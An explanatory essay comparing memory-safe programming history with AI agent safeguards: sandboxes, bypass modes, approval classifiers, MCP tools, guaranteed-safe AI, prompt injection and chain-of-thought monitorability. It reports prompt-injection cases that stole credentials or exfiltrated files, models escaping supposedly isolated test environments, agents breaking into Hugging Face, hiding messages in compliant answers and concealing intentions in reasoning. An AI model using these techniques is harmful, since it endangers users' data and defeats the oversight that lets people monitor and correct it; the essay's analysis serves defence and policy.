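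Unlike the bounds checks that Hoare's ALGOL customers chose to keep, a prompt takes some effort every time.

A sandbox reduces that effort because nobody has to judge an action that can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer judged the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted the user.

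Stricter checks nearly always made C programs slower, whereas a sandbox can save its users time. But Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and users have to change the settings whenever the agent needs another folder or website. In the version Anthropic documented in May 2026, if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code's default was to show a warning and run commands without it.

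### Bypass settings and Rust's unsafe blocks

An unsafe block helps reviewers because it has a clear label, covers little code, stays in the source and has an author who can justify it. A setting that turns off approvals is also a clearly labelled escape hatch, but it has few of the other advantages.

Both products warn users by putting "dangerously" in the name of the bypass flag, and Claude Code also displays "bypass permissions on" while the mode is active. Codex's flag has a short alias, `--yolo`, which is easier to type but a much weaker warning.

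Bypass mode covers far more than an unsafe block does. In Claude Code, it applies to every action until the user leaves it, with a few exceptions. For example, deny rules still work, and a command that would delete the user's home directory still brings up a prompt. In recent versions, users can turn off even that prompt with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

Claude Code has a closer counterpart to the unsafe block, a feature Anthropic calls an "escape hatch". When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask to run that one command outside it. The request normally goes through the usual approval process, but in bypass mode the command can run outside the sandbox without approval. An organisation can disable the escape hatch.

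A reviewer can search a Rust program for unsafe blocks before anyone runs it. An agent's actions leave a record only afterwards, and that record is less reliable. The finished code looks the same whichever mode the agent was in. Codex can log every approval decision and whether it came from the user or the settings, but it exports these logs only if someone turns the feature on. Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the user's computer. In auto mode, the classifier is supposed to block the agent from editing its transcripts, but bypass mode has no classifier.

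When a user first starts an interactive session in bypass mode, Claude Code asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks. It remembers the answer, and it never asks in non-interactive runs. Administrators can forbid the mode, and a downloaded project can't turn it on through its own settings file. Java's "integrity by default" policy likewise stops a library from opening an escape hatch by itself. But bypass mode is more like a compiler switch that removes the bounds checks from an entire program than like an unsafe block. A programmer who writes an unsafe block can explain why a particular operation is safe, while a user who turns off approvals accepts responsibility for commands that the agent hasn't yet proposed.

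### Why prompts and bypasses can make sense

Approval prompts let a company release an agent before anyone has worked out exactly what it should be allowed to do. ELBA's policy stopped an agent from inviting a colleague whose address came from a web page, but a user who saw a prompt could check the address and approve the invitation. Without prompts, companies would have had to release the early products with either much tighter limits or none.

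Bypassing approval prompts can also be safer than relying on approvals that nobody reads, if the agent runs in a container or virtual machine that holds nothing valuable. Anthropic publishes a container design partly so that Claude Code can work unattended. In a February 2026 security exercise, one of its researchers tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request had little basis for flagging the theft, because the instruction was part of that request. A container without the credentials, or without open network access, would have prevented it.

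The quarter of sessions that start in bypass mode may be less alarming than it sounds, because some may run in containers. Anthropic's figures don't separate those from sessions on an ordinary laptop, though that would be the most useful thing to know about them.

A container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that with Codex's checks off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. Data can also leave through a permitted connection. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the files through because Anthropic's servers were on the approved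 list. Anthropic now rejects requests that carry anyone else's key, and thinks of each approved address as a capability to do everything the site offers.

Isolation can also fail. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

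Automatic approval is meant for the many people who won't set up a container or read every prompt. When Anthropic introduced it, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic called automatic approval a big improvement on bypass mode but arguably worse than careful manual review.

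How much protection a second model adds depends on how easily the first is fooled. Anthropic commissioned a test with 720 injection attempts per model. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% of attempts succeeded in bypass mode and none in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review, although OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

Neither company presents the second model as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of reviewer ever to provide a firm guarantee, and OpenAI's reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a user can type "don't push" and the classifier will block attempts to publish code. But the restriction may be lost if the agent later shortens a long conversation to save space and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

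### Outside tools

Agents get many of their abilities from outside tools, such as a connection to a company's database. Agents commonly connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a separate program called an MCP server provides the tool. These servers are the nearest counterpart to C code called through Rust's foreign function interface. The agent's rules can determine whether it calls a tool, but they don't control what the tool's own code does.

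Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. Cowork was once stricter and ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic gave this up because the servers were harder to audit there, updates to the virtual machine caused trouble with software the servers relied on, and some servers needed local programs, such as databases, outside the virtual machine. As with Rust's calls into C, existing software had to keep working.

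Codex also relies partly on how suppliers label their tools. It always asks for approval before calling a tool labeled "destructive", but the supplier decides whether to attach that label. Rust's compiler similarly accepts declarations of C functions without checking them, but a Rust programmer has no motive to write a false one, whereas the maker of a malicious tool has a good reason to leave off the label.

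The owner of a remote tool can change it at any time after the user has approved it, a problem that a C library on the user's own disk doesn't have. Even a tool with an honest owner can pass on a prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in a project description from GitHub. If the agent then sends data to an attacker, the log may show only a successful, authorised call.

In one respect, outside tools are easier to contain than C code. A local MCP server doesn't share its caller's memory, so the operating system can confine it. Anthropic offers a single sandbox for Claude Code and its local MCP servers, but according to its documentation, this is still a test version that users have to configure themselves. The sandbox can't confine the code of a remote tool, which runs on someone else's computer.

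### What a memory-safe agent still allows

Writing the agent itself in a safe language solves a different problem. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and three similar open-source assistants. These assistants run on the user's machine, connect to messages and files, and can install "skills" written by strangers. The researchers tried 16 attacks on each assistant and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

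| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Failed | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rust core, security as the main aim | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | small Python core | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The attacks that worked on IronClaw included reading another user's data, changing the agent's configuration, sending messages to strangers and altering the log. None of them needed a memory error. Pirch and colleagues recommend safe languages for the parts of an agent that read untrusted input or enforce its rules. But they point out that memory safety doesn't prevent prompt injection, malicious skills or a wrong decision about who may do what.

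The test included only one agent of each design, so it can't isolate the effect of the language. Still, Nanobot is written in Python, which is also memory-safe, and it blocked more attacks than IronClaw. The difference came from ordinary design decisions, such as whether one user could reach another's stored data. Sandboxing stopped most of the attacks on files and credentials, but some got through small gaps. For example, IronClaw sandboxes its tools, except those it calls through an MCP server.

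## Where AI differs from software in what drove these outcomes

Few people read approval prompts carefully, much as few managers asked for Ada waivers, and an agent's outside tools aren't bound by its rules, much as C code isn't bound by Rust's. The history of safe languages is a guide to AI only where similar outcomes have the same causes, and in several places they don't.

### Why harm is harder to specify than memory safety

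A compiler can enforce memory safety in a payroll program without any information about payroll. The program's code defines which memory accesses are valid. If it requests an array of four numbers, for example, positions 0 to 3 are valid. Nobody has to list the permitted positions separately, so a language's designers could write one rule that protects every program in the language.

Harm has no precise definition. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Even within software, an AI agent's ordinary request to someone else's database might trigger an unknown flaw. Proving that it won't would require a full description of that database, including the flaw.

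*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to supply the missing information. Its design puts three components between an AI and the world. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier must prove that a proposed output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least calculate an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Nobody needs to understand the AI itself, since its proposals take effect only after the verifier approves them.

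They grade specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column, added to their list, shows rough counterparts to the lower levels among the agents of 2026.

| Level | Specification | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | bypass mode |
| 1 | people judge by intuition | approval prompts |
| 2 | ordinary language that an AI interprets | Claude Code's classifier |
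| 3 | hand-written formal rules for limited properties | TACIT and ELBA |

Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases. Requiring an AI never to give advice it believes is harmful would not avoid the difficulty, because someone would then have to extract the AI's beliefs.

A valid proof also inherits any mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least

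(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower limit is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Engineers already accept a version of this gap. NASA's engineers used formal verification on a computer design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself.

Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the most serious dangers. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued in 2024 that nobody should expect provably safe machines for making DNA. He held that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body at the level of molecules. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

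Ammann answers that a model can be correct without being exact. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as Milner's type checker rejected some harmless programs. It makes the problem far smaller, but it wouldn't detect a toxin or a virus that attacks wheat.

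Ammann also suggests proving less at each step. A power grid, for example, could have an advanced AI controller and a simple backup. Before each move, the verifier would check only that the backup could still return the grid to a safe state, and would give the backup control if the AI's next moves might make that impossible. Someone would still have to define which states are safe, but not what counts as good grid management.

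These replies are strongest for systems that engineers already understand. Ammann recommends the approach for grids and supply chains but thinks it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds had turned down an offer to co-author the position paper. In the discussion below Ammann's post, he complained that advocates talk about closed domains when asked whether the idea is feasible, and about general AI when asked why it matters. This seems a fair criticism of the case for urgency, but it doesn't show that the method would fail on a grid.

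Some of the other objections are weaker. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't have to promise zero failures. No program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it is secure, and some critics argue that this makes proof impossible in principle. But a checker doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject whatever it can't prove secure, as type checkers do.

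Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gave the most practical reply. He would have a safety board handle the biology and approve a list of DNA sequences. The proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. It wouldn't need to define "harmful", and the property to be proved would be close to an ordinary access rule.

Many useful AI properties can be stated without defining harm, such as that an agent writes only to listed folders, a secret never reaches the network, or a data centre uses no more than a fixed amount of computing. But somebody still has to choose the folders, the secrets or the limit. A program's request for memory specifies its own limits, whereas a request to "sort out my invoices" does not. A model could draft the list of permissions from the user's request, but its judgement would then be part of the trusted base. The closest match to memory safety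 is the rule that every action must pass through a checker that the agent can't alter. This rule applies to every agent, whatever its task.

### The British programme after two changes of plan

ARIA, a British government research agency, has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024, directed first by Dalrymple and then by Ammann. The programme was supposed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

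In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose, because ordinary models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same skills anyway. Ammann explains in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead. She also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, it now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The programme ends in 2027.

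ARIA changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and the growing danger of AI-assisted attacks. But specifications are also easiest to write for software, and an earlier American programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even in a manned helicopter. ARIA cancelled the physical round before it began, so the change of plan is weak evidence about whether the original idea would have worked. Some smaller projects have continued, including one on drug supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

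AI-written proofs have since become much easier to produce, which supports Ammann's optimism about that half of the problem. But the large batch of proofs for C libraries established that programs don't crash, a property that can be specified without defining harm.

### Why a database can separate instructions from data

Safe languages and databases have reliable ways to stop data from acting as instructions. Suppose a website looks up a staff member by pasting a visitor's text between two quotation marks in a query. The first query below is what the programmer expects. The second is what the database receives if the visitor types `' OR 'a' = 'a`.

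```sql
SELECT * FROM staff WHERE name = 'Ann'
SELECT * FROM staff WHERE name = '' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the second query returns everybody. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the query with a blank where the name should go, and the database works out the query's structure before filling in the name, so nothing the visitor types can change that structure.

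A language model never fixes a structure in this way. In an example from David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the model as one text. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its own. They can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

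*ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. ASIDE rotates the numbers for data, so that the same word has one representation in an instruction and another in a document. The researchers fine-tuned plain models with this change and left out training against attacks, to isolate the effect of the design. The rotation marks text as data by design, but the model still has to learn how to treat marked text. Arm's memory tagging also uses marks, but the processor stops the program when two tags don't match, whereas nothing in ASIDE stops a model from following a sentence marked as data.

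Even if a mark perfectly separated instructions from data, users would often want an agent to act on instructions in the data it reads, for instance when they ask it to work through a list of tasks in an email. Databases don't have this problem, because they never need to execute a person's name as a command.

The nearest AI equivalent to a parameterised query is a system outside the model, such as CaMeL, that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any data. But the agent then can't adapt its plan, whereas a website loses nothing comparable by using parameterised queries.

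Web developers were still slow to use them. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few were protected. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave as companies build AI into most of their applications. A good remedy was not enough to prevent the first wave, and the remedy available for agents is more restrictive.

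### Agents that may look for faults

Programmers resented strict checkers, but they mostly responded by choosing another language or using an escape hatch. They had little reason to search the checker for faults. An AI agent might search for them if its training rewarded it for getting past a check, and AI models have already shown that they can find such faults.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He is right about the checker, which can be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. But an agent can also exploit a weak specification, and the result will pass even a perfect checker.

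An AI could also hide a message in an answer that meets every rule. As a defence, Ammann proposes requiring proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If *N* answers were acceptable, its choice could convey up to log₂(*N* + 1) bits, or about ten bits for a thousand answers. Sorting a list of numbers has one correct answer, but there are a huge number of acceptable ways to write an email to a customer. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what share of economically valuable work would meet the condition, and that share is probably small.

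However, AI removes one of the main historical objections to strict languages, at least for code that agents write. Programmers who had no time to learn these languages, or who disliked writing declarations, used to avoid them. The models in TACIT's and ELBA's trials wrote Scala and Haskell with few type errors, and fixed most of those using the compiler's messages.

Even if an agent accepts any type system, people are still impatient with checks. The user decides whether to turn on bypass mode, and the company decides which checks to include. If the owner finds the checks annoying, the agent will run without a type system.

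### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other models can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model plans to cheat or do damage. Models reason in text partly because a standard model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word or part of a word. A long calculation therefore has to continue through the text, where the model can read its earlier steps.

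Some researchers want developers to preserve readable reasoning as a constraint on the model's design. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, warned that the opportunity to monitor this reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider it when making design decisions. C's defenders had to add memory safety, whereas readable reasoning came with the model's design, and developers can lose it while trying to improve something else.

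Developers can lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning if they let the model do more work between words. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure, first proposed at Google DeepMind, of the longest chain of reasoning a model can carry out without putting any of it into words. For example, if a model with 100 layers ran each input through those layers four times before producing a word, it could take about 400 steps in a row with nothing for a monitor to read.

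OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, may have a design of this kind. Press reports called it a "looped transformer", which OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed. OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in Davies and Bearman, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). It also found that Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. No developer has confirmed that a leading model reasons entirely without text.

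Readable reasoning has fairly clear benefits. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

How much a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable is much less clear. OpenAI found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, but it takes more computing. Davies and Bearman expect that removing the need for text could make models considerably more efficient and capable, but they give no figure. No developer seems to have published a comparison of otherwise similar models with and without the restriction, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether it reduces a model's ability by 2% or by half. For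 C, by contrast, researchers could list how much each defence slowed programs down, and those figures explained quite well which defences developers adopted.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them without changing its behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises against training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Korbak, Carroll and Baker, in *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability*, restate OpenAI's commitment not to apply direct training pressure to this reasoning. They also found that models were still poor at controlling what they wrote there, which makes deliberate concealment less likely for now. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way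 to train models to be easier to monitor. That could help, but as with any trained disposition, it would be uncertain whether the effect held on unfamiliar inputs.

No compiler checks whether a model's reasoning is readable, but part of that constraint could be checked in a similar way. An engineer can calculate a model's opaque depth (roughly, how much sequential reasoning it can do without writing any of it down) from its design, before anyone runs it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls for companies to publish this figure for their most advanced models and have outside evaluators verify it. A low figure would limit hidden reasoning, but wouldn't show that the visible text accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

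Researchers also disagree about whether companies should commit to a result, such as reasoning that monitors can use well enough, or to a design, such as never training models that reason in numbers instead of words. The post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes committing to a result. One reader replied that committing to a design would be better while companies are competing as they are now. A design is easier to check than a result that each company measures with its own tests. But a rule that names a technology can remain in force after the reasons for it are gone, as the Ada mandate did.

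### Finding something to count

Microsoft's 70% figure for memory-safety vulnerabilities and Android's falling totals made progress in software visible. These figures were persuasive partly because a memory error is easy to confirm. A given input either makes the program access the wrong memory or it doesn't, and anyone with the program can repeat the test. An attack on an AI model is harder to confirm because it may work once in 20 attempts and stop working when the company updates the model.

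Davies and Bearman looked for metrics that could show whether monitoring is getting better or worse. They scored 21 candidates on how informative and practical each was, then chose one for each of the five conditions that monitoring depends on.

| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for hard tasks | details of its design, and outside access to the raw text |
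| People can read the text | a legibility score |
| The text matches what the model computed | scores on tests of faithfulness |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | the share that it misses |
| Reading the text adds something | the gain over watching actions alone |

The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail shows where monitoring first broke down. In October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed all five conditions, but each condition had been reported by at least one of them. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, because they want developers to use the best ones available and to have less chance to game them. But this means one company's score can't be compared with another's, or with its own from a year earlier if it has changed the test. Most of the results also come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat.

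Publicity may not be enough either. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew criticism, including from a US senator, but the company had released the model anyway.

These figures measure how well one safeguard works, not how often agents do something wrong. A closer equivalent to a flaw database would count breaches of rules that don't mention harm, such as writes outside an agent's permitted folders per million actions. It would also need the share of sessions that ran with the checks off, since an agent can't break a rule that isn't turned on. Much of this data could come from logs. David C advises developers to record tool calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. But the companies own those logs, and they would have to agree on what counts as a breach, which Rust and C programmers still haven't done for memory errors.

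### Replacing software within months

C survived partly because nobody could afford to rewrite billions of lines of existing code. Agent software has no comparable mass of old code, and companies replace much of their agent code within months. A better design could therefore spread through AI products much faster than Rust has spread through operating systems.

Fast replacement leaves people less time to find and fix the flaws in each version. If flaws in agent software had the 2.5-year half-life found in Android's data, a version replaced after six months would have lost only 13% of them, and its replacement would bring new ones. With a half-life of one year, it would have lost 29%. Developers who replace their software this often can't rely on age to make it safe, so they gain more from ruling out a class of error in advance.

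A constraint in the surrounding software can also stay in place when the model changes, whereas a company has to repeat at least some of its safety training and testing for each new model. Constraints on the model's own design are at greater risk, because a company could drop them each time it builds a new model.

AI has a legacy problem in the systems that agents connect to. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tools out of its virtual machine partly because the tools needed other programs on the user's computer. A company that has connected an agent to its email, databases and payment system will be reluctant to break those connections for a stricter design, even if it replaces the agent twice a year.

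### Laws and standards in late 2026

No law in force in late 2026 appears to require architectural constraints on AI agents in general. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Its rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, require that a person can interrupt the system and that the system can resist manipulated inputs, but they leave most of the method to the developer. Developers also choose whether to make a model's reasoning readable and whether to disclose anything about it.

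David C connects his advice on limiting AI agents with ETSI TS 104 223, a European specification of basic security requirements for AI. ETSI's specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

The Defense Department could name the language it wanted and check whether a project had used it. A regulator that required agents to be harmless would have nothing so definite to check. It could more easily require that every action pass through a checker the agent can't change, and that the checker keep a record showing when somebody turned the checker off.
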